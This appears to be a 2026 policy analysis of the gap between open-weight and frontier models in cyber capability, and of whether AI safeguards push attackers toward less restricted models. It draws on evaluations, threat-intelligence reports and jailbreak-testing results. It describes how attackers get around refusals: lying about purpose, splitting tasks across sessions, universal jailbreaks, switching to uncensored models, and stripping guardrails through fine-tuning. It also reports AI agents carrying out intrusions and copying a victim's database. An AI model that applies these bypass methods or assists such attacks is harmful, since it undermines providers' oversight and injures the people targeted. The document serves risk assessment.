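AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, two of the strongest open-weight models of the time. The first part of the test had 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded beginners to ones that require at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before it.

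In the second part, the models had to carry out long attacks on simulated networks without human help. Attacking one network required 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not at the frontier of cyber capability even at release.

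AISI concludes that open models trail closed models by 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity, compared with 6 to 10 months in its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. It probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its set-up to them. The simulated networks also had no defenders watching for intruders. The lag may grow, because the closed models in the comparison predate Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI has recorded. AISI says it cannot predict from its result whether open models will make similar jumps.

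CAISI's assessment agrees that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6. But a lag of a few months can be a wide gap in ability when the frontier moves quickly. CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with newer models, whose filters it had arranged to have switched off. The figures are percentages, and higher is better:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
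| FrontierScience (olympiad-level science problems) | 74.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public software tasks) | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (private software tasks) | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive (security puzzles) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building exploits for known flaws) | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 nearly matched the closed models on the graduate-level science questions but scored far below them on exploits.

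Kimi K3 only slightly narrowed the gap with the leading US models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench in the joint British and American test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading US models. K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models reached it in 20 on average. In a 32-step simulated attack, K3 got to step 17 on average, and the best US models got to between steps 28 and 29. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its attempts.

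Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber capability, was 6 to 7 months behind closed models. This is at the upper end of AISI's range, but it doesn't show that the gap has widened since July, because the two organisations used different tests.

### Biology and chemistry

AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw inferences about other capabilities. There is much less evidence on biology and chemistry, and it does not give a lag in months. GLM-5.2 came close to the best closed models on CAISI's science tests, which include biology and chemistry, but exam questions do not measure whether a model can guide someone through laboratory work. GLM-5.2 also answered more of CAISI's sensitive biology questions than the US models did, and in more detail. CAISI's test did not measure whether those answers were correct.

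The most direct comparison is a test that OpenAI ran in 2025 before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the model for harmful uses to see what an attacker could do with it after release. The researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

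OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. It then trained one version to do as well as possible at biology, with web browsing, and another at cybersecurity. It compared both with o3, its own closed model, which it rated below the "High" level of risk in both fields. The biology version scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below it on the others. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 model with browsing. It still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. The cybersecurity version did worse than o3.

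OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it added little to the risk from existing open models. In making this comparison, OpenAI did not train the rival models for harmful tasks, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them. The true marginal risk of gpt-oss may therefore have been even smaller.

In 2025, OpenAI found that the strongest open model, even after harmful training, stayed roughly at or below o3's level. Open models have since moved well beyond that baseline in general ability. On Epoch's index, gpt-oss scores 141, o3 scores 147 and Kimi K2.6 scores 152, so the 2025 finding is weak evidence about today's models. General scores don't measure how much more dangerous the new models are in biology. Measuring that would require repeating OpenAI's experiment on them.

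As existing open models improve, a new release can also pass a comparison with them more easily. Each developer can truthfully find that its release adds little to what is already available, even though a series of such releases adds up to a large increase in what attackers can do.

Leaving dangerous biology out of the training data might slow this process, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved several biological datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model did about as well at biology as a similar model trained without the reduction. Casper and colleagues cite other experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about dangerous biology. They suggest that the outcome may depend on how the developer filters the data.

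### What models agree to help with

An uncovered model is useful to a malicious actor only if it complies with harmful requests and is capable enough to fulfill them. In 2026, counter-terrorism specialists ran a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight and four closed. They listed 152 ways to misuse AI for terrorism, tested 26 categories from the list, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Each test used a single text prompt, with no follow-up or jailbreak.

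The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15%, they answered after warning that the request was dangerous. The graders judged that around a third of all responses gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would provide. The models refused most often on explosives, at around 80%, but complied with about two-thirds of requests on subjects such as avoiding detection and planning operations.

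Anthropic's closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, did best, so openness alone did not determine how safe a model was. But two of the models were copies whose safety training someone had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Falcon3's refusals therefore protect against people who use it as released, but not against anyone who removes them or finds a copy without them.

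The test probably understates how often a persistent user would get an answer, since a real user can try again. Graders compared the texts with search results, but nobody tested whether a person could achieve more with those texts than without them, so the result does not measure uplift in the sense of a higher chance of success.

### Why equal scores do not mean equal usefulness

Suppose an open model matches a restricted one on a benchmark. An attacker may still get less out of it.

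One reason is that the benchmark may overstate the open model's ability. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the private test of software skills. GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software benchmark in the table above and by 36 on PortBench. Some of that difference may be because PortBench is harder and so separates the models more. Clark (2026) also suggests in *Import AI 465* that open models can look strong but generalize less well to unfamiliar problems.

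Reliability matters more as an attack gets longer. In a hypothetical 32-step attack where every step must succeed, a model that completes each step 99% of the time finishes the attack in 72% of attempts, while one that completes each step 95% of the time finishes in only 19%. Two models that look almost equal on single steps can therefore differ nearly fourfold in how often they complete the attack. An attacker can retry failed steps, but on a defended network each failure may raise an alarm.

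Low prices partly make up for this. At the developers' advertised prices, a long run in AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Claude. Repetition helps if the cheaper model fails by chance, but not if it always gets stuck on a step it can't do.

Those prices are for hosted services. An attacker who wants privacy has to run the model themselves, and the largest models need expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill almost 90 top consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory. CAISI ran GLM-5.2, a smaller model, on data-centre processors. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the misuse risk from the largest open models is concentrated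 among well-resourced actors, because running and altering them takes substantial computing power and expertise. Z.ai co-wrote this framework and has a commercial interest in the question, but the hardware requirements are real.

Smaller models take longer to match frontier performance, but Epoch found in August 2025 that those able to run on consumer graphics cards did so within a year. The lag may therefore be about half a year for a criminal group that can rent servers to run larger models, and closer to a year for a novice with a gaming computer. The novice can avoid the extra wait if someone else hosts an altered copy of a larger model and sells access.

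Attackers' skill similarly limits how useful open models are to them. In June 2026, Uren wrote in *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that attackers could not simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign, but experts were already using such models to find flaws and work faster. He argues that routine hacking no longer requires a frontier model. If he is right, *e* is already close to 1 for ordinary intrusions, no matter how far open models trail on the hardest tests.

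In an Epoch experiment from October 2026, the weaker model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public but had not yet reached users, and they showed where the flaws were. An attacker who can wait for a defender to publish a fix may therefore not need a model that finds flaws by itself.

### Distillation

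Open-weight developers can catch up faster through distillation, in which they send a stronger, restricted model large numbers of requests and train their own model to produce similar answers. They need only enough access to send the requests, not the stronger model's weights.

A stronger model's safeguards limit what a developer can collect from it to train a new model through distillation. If the stronger model refuses to write an exploit, the developer gets no exploit to train on. But the filters allow ordinary programming, planning and tool use, and a model that improves at these also becomes more useful for cyberattacks. The new model has none of the original's filters or account monitoring, and its developer decides whether to train it to refuse.

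In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic based the accusation on its own records, which outsiders can't check, and it competes with the companies it named. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much ability the laboratories gained from them, or how much they would have developed on their own.

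The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 did so much worse on exploits than the leading US models. Kimi K3 may have learned general skills from a teacher model whose safeguards withheld the dangerous ones. Its developer may also simply have done less training on security tasks, and the test results are consistent with both explanations.

If distillation contributes much to open models, the form of a restriction affects how long they take to catch up. Outsiders can't distil a withheld model unless they obtain an account with access to it or copies of its outputs. A filtered public version lets them collect any output the filters allow. Anthropic released Fable 5, with such filters, two months after it announced Mythos Preview.

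## Evidence that attackers switch to less restricted models

Attackers can easily find capable models that the restrictions don't cover, but this doesn't show that restrictions cause them to switch. The most direct evidence is the logs and settings that security companies recovered from attackers' computers in 2026. These records show which models an attacker used and sometimes contain clues about why. A case counts as displacement only if the attacker sought the restricted capability, met an obstacle, switched models because of it and did harm with the substitute.

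### An operator who ran attacks with DeepSeek

In July 2026 Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, described a Chinese-speaking operator in Zhuhai who had tried to break into more than 460 targets. The operator's main tool was an AI agent running on a DeepSeek model. The operator sent the agent tasks over the messaging app Telegram, and it searched for vulnerable systems, downloaded attack code published by others and tried it.

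The agent never broke into a system. In a session from 7 May, it checked 84 installations of one product and found one that was vulnerable, but its settings blocked the attack. The agent then compared ten families of software and chose a workflow tool with about 647,000 installations worldwide. It sampled roughly 100 of the 25,209 in China and found three running vulnerable versions, but none had the unprotected entry point that the attack needed. The operator's confirmed successes came from separate manual campaigns, in which the operator stole data from three organisations and executed commands on 11 other systems.

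Unit 42 concludes that controls on Western models "likely" made them less effective for autonomous attacks, and that this likely led the operator to the most permissive model. The recovered files support only part of this. The operator made ten entries in three sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, consisting of connection tests, checks on which model was running and one request to install software. None asked for help with an attack, so Claude had nothing to refuse. The operator had also given Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, access to folders used for developing exploits, but Unit 42 recovered no Codex chat logs.

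OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its policies, and that after continued attempts it had disabled an account it believes is linked to the campaign. If OpenAI has the right account, the operator sought help from a restricted model and had requests refused.

It is harder to show that the refusals led the operator to choose DeepSeek. Unit 42 doesn't establish whether they came before or after the operator started using it. The operator had also set up four other Chinese model families, which suggests it was comparing models. It also already used DeepSeek in a separate program that sorts news about software flaws, a task no model is likely to refuse.

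The case also fails the last condition, since the attacks DeepSeek carried out did no confirmed harm. A stronger model might have failed too, because the obstacles were settings on the target systems. If AI contributed to the successful manual campaigns, it may have been the restricted model, Codex. Unit 42 notes a correlation between those campaigns and the folders opened to Codex but cannot verify that Codex did any of the work.

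### One clear switch in the prompt logs

Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, published more direct evidence in August 2026. AI coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave a history of prompts on the user's machine. Talos collected these histories from attackers. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that the attackers had exposed them online by mistake.

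One Spanish-speaking attacker looked for flaws in small applications that run inside Telegram, apparently to get at their users' cryptocurrency. The first model refused to help. After spending a lot of time trying to persuade it, the attacker moved the work to an uncensored model, which completed it quickly. An agent then worked through a list of targets by itself. In at least one case, it copied an application's database, which held records of over 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallets, and prepared a withdrawal.

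This case meets all four conditions. Talos could trace the request, the refusal and the switch to another model in order, and the theft of the database was real harm even if the withdrawal never went through. The second model was good enough for this job, but Talos describes it only as uncensored, so it is unclear how much capability the attacker gave up by switching.

Most of the other attackers had no need to switch. Talos found that most could get hosted models to comply without any sophisticated technique. In one set of operations, which compromised organisations mainly in South-East Asia, it found little or no sign that a safeguard had intervened. Attackers rarely switch when safeguards are weak, so the rarity of switching in these logs can't be used to predict how many would switch if the safeguards were stronger.

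Some attackers kept arguing after a model refused to help. One, who knew little about programming, was building a tool for denial-of-service attacks and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model began to object only after it had supplied a basic working version, and the attacker then tried repeatedly to get more help from it. Another operator, whose work may have been partly legitimate security testing, met refusals on some tasks but got help with others, and used that help to try about 1.9 million passwords on a website, none of which worked.

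Press coverage made switching sound more common than this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions* summarises the research by saying that where models refused, "actors switched", but its example involves a single operator.

The logs also cannot show what share of attackers switch, because Talos studied files that cloud-based tools leave behind, and an attacker who had already moved entirely to a private model would leave few or none.

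### Why Chinese groups prefer DeepSeek

TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, has scripts and logs that show hackers affiliated with the Chinese government using DeepSeek at many stages of their attacks, according to a syndicated report carried by NDTV. One group used DeepSeek to write exploits. Another used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. A third attacked a Taiwanese company's email system with a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek, though TeamT5 couldn't be sure.

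Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, attributes attackers' preference for DeepSeek to its being fairly powerful with "very low cyber guardrails". He adds that Western models are highly sought after, but their guardrails take much more effort to bypass. This suggests that many groups would use a Western model if they could do so easily, which must be true if restrictions are displacing them. But Li's explanation is expert opinion about a general preference, and it doesn't document any particular group that switched after a Western model refused its requests.

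Li's explanation also suggests a kind of displacement that can occur without meeting the four conditions. A group that knows how strict a Western model is may never try it, so investigators would find no refusal. Only evidence of the group's reasoning, such as messages between its members, could show that the restriction changed its choice.

TeamT5 also mentions that DeepSeek is cheap to run and can be customised. Cost seems to matter a good deal. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is more powerful than DeepSeek's models and also has weak safeguards, but TeamT5 had recorded no incidents involving it and believes it is too expensive for hackers to run. K3 was also new, so some groups may not have tried it yet.

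According to TeamT5, state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began giving routine tasks to AI. Restrictions on Western models may not have caused any of that growth, because a group that gains a cheap AI assistant can attack more targets whether or not it would have preferred a different one.

Some Chinese hackers still use American models. A group called Slime22 used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems after breaking in, even though Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled companies from its services. The security firm CyCraft found that a Chinese company with about ten employees had used ChatGPT during an attack on a Western think tank. The company sold hacking software to at least four groups, so its access to a restricted model could have helped several attackers.

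### Vapor Panda's eleven-day campaign

In October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported a much larger campaign by Vapor Panda, an espionage group it links to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* gives these figures for the eleven days from 17 October:

- The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecom providers and US defence companies.
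- CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations after breaking in, and had installed a backdoor there.
- The group tried passwords against accounts at no fewer than 12 other organisations.

CrowdStrike did not give a separate total for compromised organisations. The figure of 200 counts targets, and an attempt to guess passwords is not a break-in, so the evidence firmly supports only nine intrusions, less than 5% of the targets. The true number may be higher, since CrowdStrike can detect intrusions only where someone has installed detection tools.

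The group's agents ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator gave instructions at decision points and, in one attack, supplied authentication keys from an old leak. This was the first time CrowdStrike had seen the group use AI tools.

The campaign therefore meets the condition of harm but not the others. The published accounts contain no sign that Vapor Panda asked a restricted model for help or was refused. If the group used no AI before DeepSeek, it did not switch models, and it may never have considered another. The unidentified second model might even have been a restricted one.

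In the formula for remaining harm, *s* is the share of attackers who switch models and *e* is how much effectiveness they keep. Vapor Panda's campaign shows that an experienced team can do real damage with a largely Chinese set-up, which gives some information about *e* but almost none about *s*.

### Frameworks that accept any model

Vapor Panda ran its models through ARTEX, an open-source attack framework. ARTEX has no model of its own. It gives a model tools, including a command line, a shared record of what the agents have discovered and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks. According to iTnews, ARTEX's documentation suggests that it can connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, or to any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface. Many providers copy that interface so that customers can switch to them easily.

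A harness makes it easier to switch models. An attacker who has built all their software around one company's model may lose weeks of work when the company closes their account. With ARTEX, the tools and records of the target stay on the attacker's own server, and the attacker only has to connect another model. Some people who would otherwise have given up may therefore continue, which raises *s*.

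The harness probably raises *e* as well, by supplying some of the memory and planning that a weaker model lacks. But better tools alone won't help a model find a flaw that is too difficult for it, and AISI found that open-weight models still trail closed ones in cybersecurity by some months. The attacker may also have to rewrite instructions that suited the old model.

The same flexibility lets attackers return to a restricted model whenever they find a way to use it. The spread of such frameworks is therefore evidence only that moving in either direction has become easier, not that attackers are abandoning Western models.

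The developer of the ARTEX framework withdrew its code in October 2026 because of misuse, but copies still circulate, including a commercial edition. Google's researchers had seen several groups, including extortion gangs, use it since late August. Microsoft connected it to Storm-0940, another group aligned with China, which in several cases gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems less than three hours after first targeting the victim. CrowdStrike also found ARTEX in attacks on South Korean financial institutions, which it says were probably the work of an individual in China.

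Attackers also have alternatives. Help Net Security describes a campaign, reported by the security company Kaspersky, in which Chinese-speaking operators used a framework called CyberStrikeAI against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. The operators broke in by hand, and once they had installed the agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the network's administrator accounts. Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* reports that Google has seen attackers use or test two other frameworks, CAIRN and PentAGI.

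### Models that people run themselves

Unlike attackers who connect to DeepSeek's own service, those who run an open-weight model on their own computers don't depend on a provider. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open-weight models that were reachable from the internet through Ollama, a program for running models locally. They found thousands, and in hundreds of cases someone had deliberately removed the guardrails, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax.

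The researchers could read the system prompts (standing instructions that tell a model how to behave) for about a quarter of the models they observed. They judged that 7.5% of these prompts, representing roughly 2% of all the models, could enable harmful activity. Harmful prompts may be more or less common among those they couldn't read.

People who remove a model's guardrails evidently want to avoid its restrictions, but some of them are hobbyists and security researchers. The survey shows that there is plenty of opportunity to switch, but it does not establish whether the models' owners had first tried a restricted service, or how many people switched because of a restriction. It also misses models kept off the public internet, as a careful criminal's model probably would be.

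The survey also identified the risk of criminals taking over other people's exposed computers and using the models on them for spam, phishing or disinformation. This would make the high price of hardware, which should keep the larger open models out of a novice's reach, less of an obstacle.

The uses that the researchers identified include, in some cases, child sexual abuse material. A private model would attract these offenders even if no hosted model ever refused, because a hosted provider can keep records and report its users to the police. An offender who starts with a private model to avoid being caught did not switch because of a refusal, although monitoring by hosted services may have influenced the choice. The same ambiguity applies to open models that generate images. A count of abusive images made with them would measure the harm they do, but not how much of it moved there because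 other models were restricted.

### Attackers who stay with hosted models

Several signs suggest that criminals are still strongly interested in hosted Western models. That interest should be falling if restrictions were driving most attackers away. Transmit Security, a company that sells identity protection, relays a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. A mention may be a complaint or a question, so this measures interest better than use.

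Criminals also pay for access to hosted models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) is a series of reports on how attackers use AI. Its September report reported that marketplace prices for stolen credentials had more than doubled in 2026, according to the National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*. Strong demand could explain this, but so could better security that leaves fewer credentials to steal. In November, the group also described underground services that resell unauthorised access to high-performance models. Their customers evidently think a restricted model is worth paying for, even though they could download an open one for free.

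An attacker may also want both restricted and less restricted models. In September, Google described an intrusion in which an attacker got into a victim's cloud account and enabled its commercial AI services. SecurityBrief reports that the attacker then asked for more graphics hardware to keep unauthorised AI workloads running. The victim would have paid for both the services and the hardware.

Criminals who appear to have left restricted models may still be using them. Cisco Talos' *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* explains that some criminals developed their own models because popular ones had significant guardrails. But Google found that some products sold as private, custom-built criminal models were wrappers, programs that pass the customer's requests to a commercial AI service. A buyer may believe they have escaped the restrictions, but the commercial provider can still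 detect the misuse and cut off the account. Researchers who measure switching by counting advertisements for criminal models would wrongly include these customers.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers included a suspected Russian espionage operator, who targeted more than 20 organisations, and suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. The attackers used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stricter safeguards against such activity.

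This could mean that attackers settled for the same company's less restricted models. An older model from the same provider may well be the easiest substitute, since attackers already have an account and know how the model behaves. But there are other explanations. Fable had been public for less than three months when the period ended, and Mythos was never open to everyone. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detects. And the ordinary Claude models were evidently good enough for serious attacks, so many attackers may have had little reason to try anything stronger.

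### Price, language, regional blocks and privacy

Security experts often treat the use of open models as a response to safeguards. In August 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported from a conference that attackers were turning to open-weight models to get around guardrails on frontier models, but it gave no figures for how many had done so. John Hultquist, the chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, gave a somewhat different reason at the same event, saying that attackers don't want to work where someone might observe them. Attackers could choose open models for several reasons, which have different implications for restrictions.

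Price is the best-supported alternative explanation. Autonomous attacks can use a lot of text. In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents processed roughly 1.4 billion input tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads. At that volume, every extra dollar per million tokens adds about $1,400 to the bill, before any discount. A state-backed team could afford this for an important target, but 200 targets with the same token use would add about $280,000. TeamT5 also observed that hackers avoid Kimi K3, a permissive but expensive model, which suggests that cost matters independently of safeguards.

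Language explains less of attackers' choice of model. The attackers in Talos' logs got a great deal of work done by writing to their AI assistants in Turkish, Portuguese and Chinese, though a Chinese-speaking operator might find a Chinese model more natural to use. Familiarity may matter more than language. CyberStrikeAI, for example, came out of the Chinese security community and is well known there, so a Chinese attacker may hear about a tool and a model that works with it from the same people.

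Regional blocks are also restrictions, and they can lead attackers to switch models even when refusals play no part. The operator Unit 42 describes could connect directly to DeepSeek but sent requests to Claude Code and Codex through an intermediary, which Unit 42 interprets as an attempt to be harder to trace. If an attacker chooses DeepSeek because Anthropic doesn't serve Chinese companies, the switch is due to the regional block. Loosening or tightening the model's filters wouldn't change which model such attackers use.

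Attackers who want privacy have good reason to run a model on their own hardware, but the operator in Unit 42's case sent requests to DeepSeek's own servers, where DeepSeek could in principle read them. Privacy therefore explains that case poorly, although the operator may have worried only about Western companies, which are more likely to share what they find with Western investigators. Wanting privacy also partly means wanting to avoid safeguards, because account monitoring is a safeguard.

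A cheap Western model with strict safeguards should attract some of DeepSeek's criminal users if price determines their choice, but very few if safeguards do. A provider could also test the two explanations by comparing the accounts it refuses just before and just after it tightens a filter, while prices stay the same, and asking investigators whether the same people appear elsewhere. None of the 2026 cases includes such a comparison.

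### Whose attacks come to light

Nearly all of the detailed evidence comes from attackers who made mistakes. Unit 42 saw one operator's files because the operator's AI agent, when asked to share something, started a file server in the wrong folder and exposed everything in it. CyCraft found a hacking company through a public shared drive containing thousands of screenshots. More careful attackers may prefer private models and leave fewer traces, so the evidence may understate switching. But it may overstate the use of autonomous agents, because the agents can cause the leaks.

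OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can report misuse on their own services but not misuse of models that people run on private machines, so their reports will make hosted models seem to play a larger part in crime than they do.

The companies that publish the evidence stand to gain from it. Palo Alto Networks advertises its AI security services within Unit 42's report. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos told Axios that companies shouldn't trust model guardrails and should build their own protections, and Cisco sells such protections. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* argues that safeguards penalise defenders while attackers freely use unconstrained models. It cites a case in which a hosted model refused to analyse forensic data for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a breach in July 2026. But most of the attackers in Talos' own logs were using hosted tools. AI providers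 have the opposite interest, and the evidence that OpenAI refused Unit 42's operator comes from OpenAI. The logs and counts in these reports are more trustworthy than the general conclusions their publishers draw.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns people who gave up. Suppose a model refuses ten people who want to attack a company. Eight abandon the idea, one finds a jailbreak and one switches to an open model. Investigators who start from the attacks will find only the last two, and might conclude that half of those refused switch models, when only one in ten did. Talos' logs don't fill this gap, because even the novices who had to prove they had permission to test a company's systems kept pressing the model, and sometimes got it to continue.

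## Getting restricted models to help: jailbreaks and disguised access

Most of the attackers whose prompt histories Cisco Talos recovered stayed with hosted models, because they could often get help simply by claiming to be doing legitimate work. In the formula for remaining harm, they count toward *j*, the share who get the restricted model to help anyway. If *j* is large, a restriction prevents little harm even when every model it doesn't cover is weak.

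### Four ways around a refusal

Strictly, a jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards, though people often use the word for any misuse of a restricted model. Three other methods exploit different weaknesses.

Malicious users can get help from a restricted model by lying about their purpose. Security staff and intruders make many of the same requests, so a provider that wants to serve security staff has to allow some requests based on the reason the user gives. Better detection of dangerous content won't stop this because the content is the same in both cases, so the provider needs to know who is asking.

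A user can also divide a harmful project into requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers. The provider may give each of these answers to thousands of programmers or students every day, and only the user sees how the answers fit together. OpenAI says it has improved the ability of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards to consider several conversations together. This should help if all the requests come from one account, but less if the user spreads them over many accounts, or takes only the innocent-looking parts to the restricted model and the rest to one that the restrictions don't cover.

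Disguised access hides who or where the user is but doesn't change what the model will answer, so someone with a disguised account may still need a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks and disguised access overlap in practice. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that a group it tracks as UNC2814 invented a security audit as cover for using Gemini, Google's model, to research flaws in routers and other devices. Google classes this as a simple form of jailbreak, but the group also lied about its purpose.

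### One answer or a whole class of answers

A jailbreak that succeeds once gives the user one forbidden answer and may not work again. A universal jailbreak works across a whole class of forbidden requests, such as everything a cybersecurity filter is meant to block. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies, who leads the red team (the staff who play the attacker) at AISI, defines the term by reference to harmful projects that require many exchanges with the model. If a project needs 40 answers that the model should refuse, a user whose jailbreak works only once is still missing 39, while a user with a universal jailbreak can expect to get most or all of them.

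Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) grades jailbreaks more finely. Anthropic's filters are broad enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it calls these requests a safety margin. It classes a jailbreak as minor if it mostly unblocks requests in this margin, as narrow and harmful if it draws out some specific dangerous behaviour, and as universal if it opens up a whole class of such behaviour.

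Anthropic is also drafting a way to score the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The draft has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can do;
- how many different harmful tasks it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn the result into an attack;
- how easily other people can get hold of the technique.

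The criterion about existing tools is a version of marginal risk. A jailbreak that completely defeats a filter can still score low on it if the answer was freely available elsewhere. Any such score depends on someone's judgement of where the line lies between harmless and dangerous help, and Anthropic and the US government disagreed about that line in June 2026.

### What a breakable safeguard achieves

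AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. A safeguard that experts can break may still prevent harm, because breaking it can take time, money or skill, and skill is the hardest of these for a novice to supply. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's work costs $1,400. A ransomware gang could easily afford that, but a novice with the same money would first have to find a willing expert.

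A safeguard might also lower the quality of the help that gets through. The formula for remaining harm leaves this out, since it counts everyone in *j* at full effect. That is roughly right for universal jailbreaks, which AISI found extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. For a narrow jailbreak, the formula overstates the harm because the attacker gets only some of the answers.

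Failed attempts also expose the user to detection. In OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests of two of its models, 41% of requests got past GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% got past the newer Astra. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, a user who could keep trying undetected would have a 59% chance of getting past Astra at least once in ten attempts, and a more than 99% chance with Sol.

Account bans change this calculation. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *b* the chance that the provider closes the account after a failed one. The user's chance of succeeding before losing the account is:

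*a* / (*a* + (1 − *a*) × *b*)

With a hypothetical *b* of 20%, this gives 32% for Astra and 78% for Sol, however many times the user is willing to try. Refusals and monitoring therefore strengthen each other, because a stronger refusal forces more attempts and each attempt gives the provider another chance to notice. Real attempts are not independent, since users learn from refusals. OpenAI also chose the test requests itself, and it says it treats accounts it judges higher risk more strictly, which would lower *a* for a user who has already attracted attention.

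### How much effort a jailbreak takes

AISI's red team measures how many hours experts need to develop a universal jailbreak. It tested the biological misuse safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. Jailbreaking the older system took 10 minutes because a publicly known weakness still worked on it. The newer one required a new jailbreak, which took more than 7 hours, about 40 times as long.

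In 2026 AISI tested GPT-5.5 for cyber misuse. The Decoder reports that the team took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Testers have had less success with Claude Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before its release. None found a universal jailbreak for cyber misuse, and Anthropic reported at the end of June that nobody had found one yet.

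| System and kind of misuse | Who tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading system, biology (2024–25) | AISI | Universal jailbreak in 10 minutes |
| Leading system released six months later, biology | AISI | Universal jailbreak in over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, cyber (2026) | AISI | Universal jailbreak in 6 hours |
| Claude Fable 5, cyber (2026) | US government, AISI, private testers, Anthropic | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours |
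| GPT-6 Astra, cyber (2026) | OpenAI | Refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests |

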